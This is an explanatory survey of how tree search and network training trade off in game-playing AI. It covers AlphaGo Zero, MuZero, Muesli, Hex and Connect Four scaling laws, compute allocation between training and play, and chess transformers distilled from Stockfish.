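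At this end of the scale, an error of 200 points in the total also changes the expected score by a factor of about three. If the full program lost one game in 10,000 because of a machine fault, the raw network would score about 20 times what the formula predicts.

The scale is more accurate for players of similar strength. A gap of 327 points predicts that AlphaGo Zero will score 87% against AlphaGo Master, and it won 89 of 100 games in a separate match with two hours per player. The tournament shows that search added a huge amount of strength, but the figure of 2,130 could well be wrong by hundreds of points.

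### Comparison with human professionals

People disagree about how well the raw network would do against human professionals. Based on the tournament's ratings, it should score about 37% against AlphaGo Fan, a program that had beaten a professional. Some readers have compared the raw network's rating of 3,055 with a list of human ratings, where the network would rank around 465th in the world.

However, that list and DeepMind's tournament may not share a scale. The only human results in DeepMind's calculation were the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, and the Lee Sedol match gave each player two hours rather than the tournament's five seconds per move. The raw network's rating comes from games against programs. On Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues' chess network was rated almost 600 points higher against humans than against programs, so a change of opponents could change a rating substantially.

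Informal estimates place the raw networks of similar Go programs at about 3 to 6 dan amateur, where 6 dan is somewhat below professional strength. These are other networks, so the estimates do not settle the question either.

The evidence suggests that the best humans were stronger than the raw network. Lee Sedol won one game in five against AlphaGo Lee, while the raw network should win only about one in 50. Five games are a small sample and the time limits differed, but the gap in win rates is large. The raw network was probably near the boundary between strong amateurs and professionals, and the tournament provides no evidence that it was superhuman.

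Agreement with professional moves is a weak guide to playing strength. The self-taught 40-block network's top move matched the professional's in 51.3% of positions, and the self-taught 20-block network's did in 49.0%. A 20-block network trained on human games matched more often, at 54.3%, but when both 20-block networks played with search, the self-taught one was winning within a day of training.

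### Search in a learned model

AlphaGo Zero's ratings compare no search with a long search, only in Go and only at the end of training. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) tested MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, with more search budgets, in more games and throughout training.

AlphaGo Zero's search uses the rules to find the position after each move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of the game. MuZero replaces them with three learned functions:

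$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k).$$

The function $h$ turns the observations so far, such as board positions or screen images, into a list of numbers $s^0$ called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible move $a^k$, $g$ predicts the immediate reward $r^k$ and the next hidden state. The function $f$ then gives move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. Each simulation runs $g$ and $f$ at most once, so it takes about as much computation as in AlphaZero.

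MuZero rules out illegal moves only at the root of its search tree. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network, which quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its games. The search can continue past the end of a game because the network is trained to keep predicting the final result there.

The program trains these functions on a stored position and the five moves that followed. It applies $g$ once for each move and compares the predictions at every step with the search's visit shares, the result and any rewards. The hidden state need not contain enough information to redraw the board. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MuZero has since influenced work on random environments, complex sets of actions and learning from fixed data.

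With the search switched off, MuZero plays from $f(h(o_1,\dots,o_t))$, a single evaluation of the current position. Its training requires more of the first hidden state than AlphaZero's training does, because the program must derive predictions for later positions from it. But the moves that lead to those positions come from the stored game, so this training does not require the network to generate candidate moves itself.

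### One network with different search budgets

In Go, MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero with 800 simulations per move, using 16 residual blocks per evaluation where AlphaZero used 20. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave both programs up to 10 seconds to think, MuZero still matched AlphaZero, which searches with the real rules, even though MuZero had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds.

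Search made much less difference in 57 Atari games. Scores rose slightly with more simulations, levelled off at around 100 and then fell a little. A single simulation, which amounts to playing from the policy network, already gave good results. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy network had internalised the benefits of search by the end of training, and that MuZero's model may be less accurate in Atari than in Go. Either could explain why extra search added so little, so the small gain alone does not show that the policy network had learned everything a good search could find.

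They also tested individual networks throughout training at several search budgets, including no search. In Ms. Pac-Man, a network trained with 50 simulations per move played better with search than without it at every stage. In Go, where the network trained with 800 simulations per move, longer searches helped much more, again throughout training.

The gap can persist during training even while the policy network improves quickly, because the search uses the same network and improves with it. This does not explain why the gap is so much larger in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute the difference to search helping most in games that require precise planning.

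The amount of search during training matters separately from the amount used in testing. In another Ms. Pac-Man experiment, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of simulations per move and tested them all with 50. Networks trained with more simulations improved faster, but even six per move, fewer than the number of possible actions, produced an effective policy.

"Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" also tested a version of MuZero whose training objective was replaced with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from experience. This version used no search in training or play, learned more slowly than standard MuZero and ended with a much lower score. Because it removed search from both training and play, the comparison cannot show what caused the lower score.

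### Separating training from play

MuZero uses search to compute its policy targets, to choose moves in its training games, and to choose moves when it is tested. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) compares five variants that differ in which of these purposes they use search for. Variants that don't use tree search for their policy targets compute them by looking only one step ahead.

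| Variant | Policy targets | Moves in training | Moves in tests | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step | Policy network | Policy network | 46.7% |
| Learn | Tree search | Policy network | Policy network | 68.5% |
| Data | One step | Tree search | Policy network | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Tree search | Tree search | Policy network | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Tree search | Tree search | Tree search | 100% |

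Scores are scaled so that 0% is an untrained network and 100% is full MuZero. The medians cover eight environments, with ten training runs per variant in each environment. Search during training raised the median from 46.7% to 90.3%, and search during play added less than ten points more. Better targets and better training games each helped, and their effects seemed additive. The policy network in these tests sampled its moves instead of always playing its top choice, which may account for part of the loss without search.

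Two of the environments are the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Hero, and a third is Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pac-Man with randomly generated mazes. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make mistakes that can't be undone. Three tasks involve controlling simulated bodies: swinging up and balancing a double pendulum (Acrobot), running (Cheetah) and standing up (Humanoid). The last environment is Go on a 9×9 board against Pachi, which used 10,000 simulations per move. MuZero used 10 simulations in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 in the other environments.

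| Environment | Learn+Data | Learn | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 100% | 92% | 109% |
| Minipacman | 97% | 68% | 105% |
| Cheetah | 95% | 89% | 76% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 93% | 46% | 58% |
| Sokoban | 88% | 69% | 0% |
| Humanoid | 88% | 77% | 86% |
| 9×9 Go | 56% | 49% | 35% |
| Acrobot | 33% | 0% | 28% |

Results varied widely between environments, which the medians don't show. In Sokoban, using search to choose moves during training achieved nothing unless the policy targets also came from tree search. In Hero and Minipacman, one-step targets did better than full MuZero when search still chose the moves during training. In Acrobot, the Learn variant failed completely, but it earned rewards when Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to reconstruct its observations, so a poor model was at least part of the problem.

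Without search in play (the Learn+Data column), MuZero keeps at least 87% of its full score in six environments, 56% in Go and 33% in Acrobot. In Go, full MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi (70–77% across training runs), and the version without search in play won 40% (34–44%).

Converted to Elo, the two win rates differ by about 235 points, far less than AlphaGo Zero's gap of 2,130. The experiments differ in almost everything, including board size, network size, amount of training, opponents and search length. Still, the comparison shows that search does not add a fixed amount of strength in Go.

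### More search, better models and worse searches

Hamrick and colleagues took fully trained agents and changed only the search they used during play, in every environment except Go. Removing the search lowered scores by a median of 7.4 percentage points. Increasing it to 625 simulations left the median score 4.7 points below the usual setting. With the larger budget, scores rose slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban but fell in Minipacman. Errors in the learned model may build up in longer searches.

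One experiment tested how much the model's errors mattered by letting the search use the real simulator instead. Across environments, this improved on the usual setting by a median of only about two points. In most of these environments, an inaccurate model therefore does not seem to be the main reason search adds little, which supports the idea that the policy network has already learned most of what this search can offer. Ms. Pac-Man is an exception, since its score more than doubled with 625 simulations in the simulator. Some of that gain may be unfair, because the simulator also reveals things the player cannot see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

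The type of search mattered more. Breadth-first search, which tries every move at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy network, made the agents play much worse, even with the real simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so a breadth-first search with five simulations evaluates each action once and picks the best. This one-ply value lookup did substantially worse than the policy network alone.

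Hamrick and colleagues suspect that the value network is unreliable for positions that follow unlikely moves, because it rarely trains on them. Picking the move with the highest value then tends to select one whose value the network overestimates. MCTS avoids much of this problem by running most of its simulations on moves to which the policy network assigns high probability.

Search also did little to help agents in unfamiliar situations. Agents trained on only 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes improved slightly on new mazes when they searched with the learned model. Searching with the simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but even then agents scored well below those trained on the new kind of maze.

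In all of these tests, computation is the only drawback of searching during play. In a real-time game, the situation can also change while the program searches. The agent in *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) commits to its next few actions while it plans, and its search begins by simulating those actions to reach the position where the new action will take effect.

### How deep the training search must be

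A shallow search in training was often enough to produce a strong policy network. Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree depth to one, two, three or five steps, or left it unlimited, and then tested the policy network without search. Depth made little difference in most environments, and two steps gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Repeating the search probably helps, since each new search starts from values that already reflect earlier ones.

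Go still depended on depth more than any other environment. The rank correlation between depth and strength was 0.96 in Go, compared with 0.59 in Sokoban, 0.55 in Acrobot and −0.88 in Minipacman, where deeper trees hurt performance. Using the full move-selection rule below the root, instead of sampling moves from the policy network, seemed to help only in Go, though this correlation fell just short of statistical significance. The agent did not learn Go at all with small numbers of simulations, while two per move were enough to learn Ms. Pac-Man well.

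### Muesli: training without deep search

Hessel and colleagues removed deep search from training as well as from play. Their program, Muesli, has a learned model like MuZero's but uses it to look only one step ahead. It estimates each action's value as the predicted reward plus the predicted value of the next state. The action's advantage, $\mathrm{adv}(a)$, is the difference between this estimate and the average value under the current policy. After scaling the advantages to a typical size of about one, Muesli computes the target

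$$\pi_{\text{target}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{prior}}(a)\, \exp\big(\mathrm{clip}(\mathrm{adv}(a), -1, 1)\big).$$

The prior $\pi_{\text{prior}}$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the policy network. Clipping the advantages limits how far a target can move from this prior. If two actions each have a prior probability of 0.5 and their advantages are at opposite limits, the target gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Muesli combines this target with a policy gradient, which makes actions more likely when the next steps of actual play go better than expected.

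On the 57 Atari games, Muesli reached a median score of 1,041%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. An improved version of MuZero, which repeats its searches on old data with newer networks, reached 1,047%. The difference is much smaller than the standard error of 40 points. However, this version of MuZero had a higher mean, 2,971% against 2,524%.

With a smaller network, Muesli did better than an agent that used MCTS for both training and play. Limiting the depth of that agent's search improved it, which suggests that the small model was too inaccurate for deep search. Muesli never searches several steps ahead, but its performance fell when Hessel and colleagues trained its model to predict only one step. Part of the benefit of MuZero's model may therefore come from how training it changes the network's shared layers.

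Hessel and colleagues also trained Muesli on 9×9 Go by self-play. Playing from its policy network alone, it won about 75% of its games against Pachi, which ran 10,000 simulations per move. They believe it was the first program to reach this level from self-play without deep search. Hamrick and colleagues' full MuZero, which ran 150 simulations per move, won 72% of its games against Pachi at the same setting. The training runs differed too much to compare the methods fairly, but a policy network alone can evidently match a player that searches, at least when the two are trained differently.

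In Hessel and colleagues' comparison, a MuZero-style agent that used 150 simulations in both training and play was stronger than Muesli. Adding tree search to Muesli only during play closed part of the gap. The rest probably came from deep search during training. In 9×9 Go, training with deep search produced better networks than training with one-step look-ahead over the same five billion frames of self-play.

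## Hex: exchanging training compute for search during play

AlphaGo Zero lost about 2,130 Elo points when it played without search, but DeepMind did not measure how much extra training would have made up the loss. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex. On a 9×9 board, ten times the training compute could replace about fifteen times the compute spent on search during play.

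### About 200 networks on seven board sizes

Hex suits such experiments because its rules are the same on a board of any size, so a researcher can make the game harder in small steps. Hex games never end in a draw, and existing programs play perfectly on boards up to 9×9, which let Jones rate agents by their distance from perfect play.

Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved copies during training, which gave about 2,800 agents to rate. Training used 64 search simulations (also called nodes) per move, far fewer than AlphaZero's 800. The ratings put perfect play at zero, so weaker agents have negative ratings.

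For each board, the analysis uses the highest rating that any network reached with a given amount of training compute. With very little compute, agents play about as well as a random player. Above some threshold their best rating rises in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute, and it levels off at perfect play. If $C$ is the training compute and $b$ the width of the board, the rising part is roughly

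$$R \approx 510\,\log_{10} C - 430\,b + \text{constant}.$$

Ten times the training compute therefore adds about 510 Elo points, and adding a row and column to the board subtracts about 430. Making up for the larger board takes about seven times the compute, since $10^{430/510} \approx 7$. Going from 3×3 to 9×9 takes six such steps, so perfect play on the 9×9 board requires about $7^6$, or 118,000, times as much training compute as on the 3×3 board. The paper's main purpose was to show that researchers can predict results on a large board from experiments on small ones, which take less compute.

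The slope of 510 describes the best network at each level of compute, and larger budgets generally favor larger networks. Training one small network for ten times as long should therefore produce a smaller gain.

### Ten times the training for fifteen times the search

Jones then varied the number of nodes that trained networks searched during play on the 9×9 board, and looked for combinations of training compute and play compute that gave the same rating. On logarithmic axes, the combinations for each rating lie close to a straight line, and the lines for different ratings are roughly parallel. Their slope shows that a network trained with ten times more compute can reach the same rating with about fifteen times less compute during play. This holds down to a search of one node, which is the raw network.

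Suppose a network reaches some rating with 64 nodes per move. With ten times the training compute, a network of the same size would need about $64/15 \approx 4$ nodes to reach that rating. Reaching it with a single node would take about $10^{1.54}$, or 34, times the original training compute, since $\log 64/\log 15 \approx 1.54$.

In this example, the raw network catches up with a search player that uses an older network. If the new network also searches 64 nodes, it becomes stronger still. The lines are parallel, so the gap between a raw network and its own search player does not appear to close with training until the search player approaches perfect play and has little left to gain.

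Anthony and colleagues' raw Hex network matched a search that used no network. But when *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) compared raw Hex networks with four kinds of search, every search significantly outperformed the network that guided it.

One of the four, the method the paper is named after, adapts the network's policy to the current position during the search, without storing a search tree. It was only about 20 Elo points weaker than MCTS on average. The players had to start from every legal first move, including very good and very bad ones, which makes rating differences look smaller. Still, the small gap suggests that much of the benefit comes from computation on the current position, whether or not a program builds a tree.

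### Why training and search might substitute for each other

Jones had expected improving play through search to take much less compute than improving it through training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in all the positions it may meet.

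This is a good reason for training to need far more compute than a single search, but it doesn't explain the exchange rate, which compares proportional increases. Even if training has to cover every position, a tenfold increase in training compute could replace a twofold increase in search or a thousandfold one. The need to cover every position also doesn't explain why the rate should stay the same from 64 nodes down to one.

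Players with equal ratings can also have different abilities. A raw network with 34 times the training may match the 64-node player's rating by making fewer mistakes in common positions while still misplaying positions that need exact calculation. The network may have learned patterns that make much of the search unnecessary, so the exchange rate does not imply that it has learned to carry out the equivalent of 64 nodes of search inside its layers.

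The paper has a separate, more speculative idea about how strength grows with compute. Imagine that each player draws random numbers, with more draws for more compute, and that the player with the highest number wins. If one player draws $m$ numbers and the other $n$, each of the $m+n$ numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability

$$\frac{m}{m+n}.$$

Jones noticed that a Hex agent with twice its opponent's training compute wins roughly two thirds of its games. The same is true of a simple game in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins, since a player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time. Perhaps training gives each agent a pool of strategies in proportion to its compute, and the agent with the best strategy wins. Jones allows that the resemblance may be a coincidence.

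The random-draw model matches the Hex results only approximately. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which studies how AI agents use extra compute, points out that independent draws gain exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute. The fitted slope in Hex is 510 points, which gives an agent with twice its opponent's compute an expected score of 71%. Over three orders of magnitude, the model predicts a gain 330 points smaller than the fit does. Real training also differs from independent draws because each round of self-play builds on the previous one.

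### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer who knows the exchange rate can calculate how to divide a fixed amount of compute between training and play. Let $T$ be the compute spent on training and $P$ the total compute spent on choosing moves afterwards, over every game the program will ever play. Ten times the training replaces fifteen times the search, so strength depends on

$$s\log T + \log P, \qquad s = \frac{\log 15}{\log 10} \approx 1.18.$$

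If the total $T + P$ is fixed, moving a little compute from play to training raises the first term at the rate $s/T$ and lowers the second at the rate $1/P$. The best division makes these rates equal, so

$$T = sP.$$

Training should receive about 1.18 times as much compute as all later play combined, or 54% of the total. This split also minimizes the total compute needed to reach a given strength. These figures are calculated from the fitted exchange rate rather than measured, and they hold only within the range of training and search that the Hex experiments covered.

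*Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, proves the general rule for dividing compute between training a model and running it (inference). If multiplying training compute by $10^{\beta}$ lets a developer cut inference compute by a factor of $10^{\alpha}$ without losing performance, the developer minimises total compute by using a share $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ of it for training. This trade-off only has to hold near the chosen split, not over many orders of magnitude.

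Suppose that a 9×9 Hex program searches 64 nodes per move, and that its training took 1 unit of compute and its play will take 100. The plan that reaches the same strength with the least total compute uses about 8.9 units for training and 7.6 for play, or 16.5 in total instead of 101. It reduces the search by a factor of 13, to about five nodes per move.

With enough play, the raw network uses the least total compute. It needs 34 times the original training compute and 1/64 of the original play compute. At the exchange rate above, cutting the search all the way to one node minimizes total compute only if play with 64 nodes would have used at least 1,900 times the compute of the original training. If nearly all of that training compute went into self-play with 64 nodes per move, the program has to play about 1,900 times as many moves as it did in the original training.

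These figures assume that the network's size is fixed and that the developer cares only about total compute. A time limit on each move can justify more training than the formula gives, because only training can be done in advance. The division between training and search is not very sensitive to the exchange rate. With $s = 0.5$, training gets a third of the compute, and with $s = 2$ it gets two thirds.

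### How far the exchange extends

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the ten-to-fifteen rate as a finding about some board games, but the experiments measured it only in Hex. Even there, it applies only until an agent plays perfectly, because neither training nor search can improve its results after that. Agents reach perfect play quickly on small boards, which leaves little room to exchange one for the other.

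Epoch AI reproduces estimates from a 2023 report by Villalobos and Atkinson that include this limit. The estimates put the usable range for MCTS at up to 1.6 orders of magnitude in both training and inference compute, or a factor of about 40 in each. This is close to the 34-fold increase in training compute that replaces a 64-node search. The range shrinks suddenly toward zero as a model approaches perfect performance. In games whose best play nobody knows, the limit may be far away. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that playing strength in such games may have no upper bound, depending on the game and on whether it allows draws.

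Villalobos and Atkinson also considered methods other than MCTS. As a rule of thumb, they expect each method to save about one order of magnitude of compute in either training or inference while adding somewhat more than one to the other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compared this with results from language models on a test of difficult science questions. A model with a tenth of the training compute needed to generate about 14 times as much text to reach the same score. This is close to the factor of fifteen in Hex, but it comes from one pair of models that reason in text instead of searching a game tree, so the agreement may well be a coincidence.

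The closest comparison in other games is *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022). Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago. In Pentago, players try to make a line of five and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. All agents used 300 simulations per move in training and in the main tests. They repeated each training run with six random seeds and rated 1,326 agents in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago.

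Elo ratings again rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute until agents neared perfect play. Neumann and Gros define a player's strength as $\gamma = 10^{R/400}$, where $R$ is the Elo rating, so the first player's expected score against the second is $\gamma_1/(\gamma_1+\gamma_2)$. The linear rise in Elo then means that strength grows as a power of compute, $\gamma \propto C^{\alpha}$. They found an exponent of 0.55 in both of the games they studied and calculated about 1.3 from the Hex results.

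| Game | Exponent | Elo per tenfold training compute | Expected score with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.3 | 510 | 71% |
| Random-draw model | 1 | 400 | 67% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |

A straight line also fits the results for these games, but its slope is less than half as steep. Neumann and Gros do not know why, but they suggest that the games may differ or that the choice of networks matters, since the Hex networks grew in both width and depth while theirs grew only in width. Either way, the random-draw model does not describe AlphaZero in general. The pattern may be common outside board games, since *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a line of the same form to single-player tasks, using Elo ratings calculated from simulated matches between agents.

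Neumann and Gros also compared fully trained Connect Four agents under limited play compute. Each agent had the same compute per move, so those with small networks could run up to about a hundred times as many simulations as those with the largest networks. Up to a certain network size, agents with larger networks still won more, even though they searched less. The trend broke down beyond that size, which was larger when every agent had more compute. The test left out agents with fewer than two simulations per move, so it does not show how well the networks played without search.

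The best network size also grows with the training budget $C$, roughly as $C^{0.62}$ in Connect Four and $C^{0.63}$ in Pentago, so ten times the training compute calls for a network about four times as large. If the same held in Hex, the fifteenfold cut in play compute in the earlier example would leave enough for four evaluations of the old network, but only about one of the new network. Measured in compute instead of nodes, a tenfold increase in training could then be nearly enough to replace the 64-node search with a larger network that plays without search. This estimate combines fits from different games and kinds of network, so it only shows how much the answer depends on network size.

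The same law implies that DeepMind's networks were too small for the compute used to train them. Neumann and Gros estimate that, if the law applies to Go, chess and shogi, networks up to a hundred times larger could have produced stronger players from the same training time. They also note that smaller networks have an advantage during play, because each evaluation takes less compute.

Larger networks do not always help. Neumann and Gros (2024) found in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that in checkers and the seed-sowing game Oware, agents improved with network size up to a point and then became weaker. Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the decline did not come from reaching the limit of perfect play. Games of Connect Four and Pentago branch out, so late positions rarely repeat, but many games of checkers and Oware lead to the same few endings,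 which makes some late positions unusually common in the training data. The larger networks predicted results better in these positions and worse in early positions that mattered more. For such games, a developer can't assume that a bigger training budget will replace even a small amount of search.

### Search and training in chess

Braun's chess study covers a much wider range of search than the Hex experiments. It trained a network with 6.3 million parameters for 2.5 days on one machine with eight GPUs. The network then played 100-game matches against Stockfish at each search budget. The table gives the rating from whichever of two opponents was more evenly matched with the network.

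| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw network) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Search added 1,593 points, half of them in the first 100 simulations. Each tenfold increase after that added less than the one before. Part of the decline in gains comes from the program exploring several lines at once to save time, four at 10,000 simulations and sixteen at 100,000, so that it chose each line before it had the results of the others. At 1,000 simulations, exploring sixteen lines at once lowered playing strength by about 45 points, which is within the uncertainty of the matches and too little to explain most of the decline.

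The Hex exchange rate cannot hold over this whole range. If it did, the raw network would match the 100,000-simulation player after about 18,000 times as much training, but Braun found almost no further improvement near the end of training. Over one 9.2-hour continuation, the average rating with 64 simulations per move was only 3 points higher in the second half than in the first. A larger network caught up with the original but did not clearly surpass it in the time available. Much larger networks or deeper searches in training might still help, but Braun did not fully test either.

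Braun also tried replacing the network with smaller ones that need less compute per simulation. One student, trained on stored search results, had 13 times fewer parameters than its teacher. When both ran 64 simulations per move, the student was 291 points weaker. It drew level when it ran 850 simulations against the teacher's 64, which required about the same amount of network arithmetic. But in the time the teacher took for 64 simulations, the student could run only 186, which left it 166 points weaker. Comparing networks by arithmetic alone can therefore be misleading when time per move is limited.

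The small network was even less competitive at longer searches. A similar student rated 2,873 with 100,000 simulations per move, about the same as the full network with 1,000. The student was one-thirteenth the size of the full network but needed 100 times as many simulations to reach about the same rating.

Another chess experiment measured the gains from both training and search, though less precisely. In *Efficient Thinking*, a paper posted on a chess programming forum, Alsakka (2026) trained a network on positions that Stockfish had evaluated. Search with 800 simulations added 286 points to the raw network, and each doubling after that added about 55, up to 12,800 simulations. Training on eight times as much data added only about 90 points, about the same as tripling the search. At the rate found in Hex, eight times the training would have replaced more than eleven times the search.

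The comparison is rough because Alsakka varied the amount of data, not training compute directly, and the ratings with search have margins of 76 to 115 points. The network also learned from a fixed teacher instead of its own improving search. If the measured rate held for training compute, $s$ would be about 0.54, and the plan that needs the least total compute would use 35% of it for training instead of 54%.

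## Chess transformers trained on Stockfish's evaluations

AlphaZero's network learns from a search that it also guides, so the network and the search improve together. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead trained chess networks on evaluations from Stockfish 16, without self-play. Stockfish uses a conventional search rather than MCTS, and the networks being trained did not influence it. The results show how much of a strong, fixed search a network can learn from labeled positions alone.

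### Fifteen billion labeled moves

The positions come from 10 million games that people played on Lichess in February 2023. After removing duplicates, Ruoss and colleagues had about 530 million positions. Stockfish then spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, called action values, and would have taken a single machine 24 years.

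Stockfish expresses an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted an advantage of $c$ centipawns to a winning chance with Lichess's formula,

$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}}.$$

A one-pawn advantage converts to a win percentage of 59%, a three-pawn advantage to 75%, and any forced checkmate to 100%. The networks were trained to predict which of 128 equal bins between 0 and 100% contains this value. The top bin begins at an advantage of about 13 pawns, so it holds every forced mate, however long, along with many other easily won positions.

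The networks are transformers, in which each layer can use information from every other element of the input when processing an element. The input is a 77-character string describing the position. The largest network has 270 million parameters and 16 layers. Two smaller ones have 9 million and 136 million parameters, with eight layers each.

Ruoss and colleagues compared three training targets, and each leads to a different way of choosing a move:

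| Target | What the network predicts | How the program chooses | Evaluations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | Winning chance after a given move | Highest value | About 30 |
| State value | Winning chance in a given position | Worst resulting position for the opponent | About 30 |
| Behavioral cloning | Stockfish's best move | Most probable move | 1 |

Only behavioral cloning trains a network to output a move policy directly. The best policy and all three main networks used action values, so their published ratings measure one-ply value lookup, in which the network scores each legal move and the highest-scoring one is played.

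### The tournament

Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament between their networks, AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish, in which each pair played 400 games. They set the 270-million-parameter network's rating to 2,299, its rating against other programs on Lichess, and calculated the other players' ratings relative to it. The table also gives the share of 10,000 Lichess puzzles that each player solved completely.

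| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy alone | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value lookup | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy alone | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value lookup | 2,418 | 95.9% |
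| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | 2,935 | 100.0% |

The 270-million-parameter transformer was 522 points stronger than AlphaZero's raw network and 307 points stronger than AlphaZero's value lookup, which is the fairer comparison because it also evaluates every legal move. AlphaZero's network had a tenth as many parameters. Leela's value lookup was 119 points stronger than the transformer, and Leela's policy network matched the transformer with a single evaluation per move.

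Leela's advantage more likely comes from its training and chess-specific design than from the kind of network it uses. Ruoss and colleagues describe Leela's T82 network as convolutional, like AlphaZero's, but *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) lists a T82 network of the same width and depth as a transformer with about 109 million parameters.

The transformer played without a search tree but was only about twice as fast as Leela searching with 400 simulations. It took 57 milliseconds per position on average, compared with Leela's 116, and was 559 points weaker. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are too slow to do well in computer chess tournaments. The transformer was much faster than its teacher, Stockfish, which took about 1.5 seconds to evaluate all the moves in a position.

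The student also remained 412 points weaker than its teacher, so its expected score against the teacher was about 8.5%. The teacher was Stockfish spending 50 milliseconds on each possible move, including obvious blunders, because every move needed a label. Stockfish was another 224 points stronger when it could divide roughly the same total time freely among the moves.

Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether larger networks would match the teacher. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but then doubling the size, with twice as many layers, added only 40. If each further doubling also added 40, matching the teacher would take ten of them, which means a network about a thousand times larger.

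The step from the middle network to the largest may not have been an improvement. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) played each of the three networks 1,000 times against a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2,000. On that scale, the smallest network rated 2,403, the middle one 2,584 and the largest 2,505. Badanin also matched all three against three other chess networks, and the largest did better than the middle one against two of them. The middle and largest networks are probably close in strength, and which one does better depends on the opponent.

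Part of the problem may be how the networks encode the board. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) argue that treating a position as a line of text hides the geometry of chess, and they built stronger networks that treat each square as a separate element. Ruoss and colleagues report using learned position encodings, which must learn from the data which squares lie on the same file or diagonal. One criticism in *Chessformer* is that Ruoss's encoding weakens the connection between opposite corners of the board, which share a diagonal, but this applies to rotary encodings rather than learned ones.

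### Puzzles and positions seen in training

On puzzles, the largest transformer nearly equaled AlphaZero with 400 simulations, but it was 171 points weaker in games. A puzzle requires a few accurate moves in a position where a strong continuation exists, while a game requires dozens of decisions and can be lost by a single blunder. A player who blunders in 1% of positions will blunder at least once in about a third of 40-move games. Puzzle scores can therefore make a network look closer in strength to a player that searches than it is.

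Memorization is a concern with so much training data. In the ordinary test set, 14.7% of positions also appear in the training set, mostly from the first few moves of the game. Ruoss and colleagues left them in so that the test would resemble real play. But only 1.33% of the puzzle positions are in the training set, far too few to explain a score of 95%.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicate positions from the training data, so the starting position counted no more than any other. When they instead showed a small network positions as often as they occur in real games, its puzzle score fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. The networks benefited from variety rather than from seeing common positions many times.

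### Depth, targets and the teacher's thinking time

A network that calculates ahead has to do so one layer at a time, so Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers. They made deeper networks narrower to keep each one at about 9 million parameters. These tests used a tenth of the games and 1,000 puzzles.

| Layers | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
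| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that depth helps up to about 16 layers, but the large gain comes between four and eight. The difference between eight and 16 is 1.8 percentage points, about the size of the sampling error with 1,000 puzzles. The four-layer network also did worse than the two-layer one, which is hard to explain by depth and suggests that individual training runs vary a lot or sometimes go wrong.

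The 32-layer network was also the narrowest, so it may have lacked the capacity to use its extra steps. A wider network might still benefit from more layers, so the leveling-off does not show that 16 steps of calculation are enough for chess.

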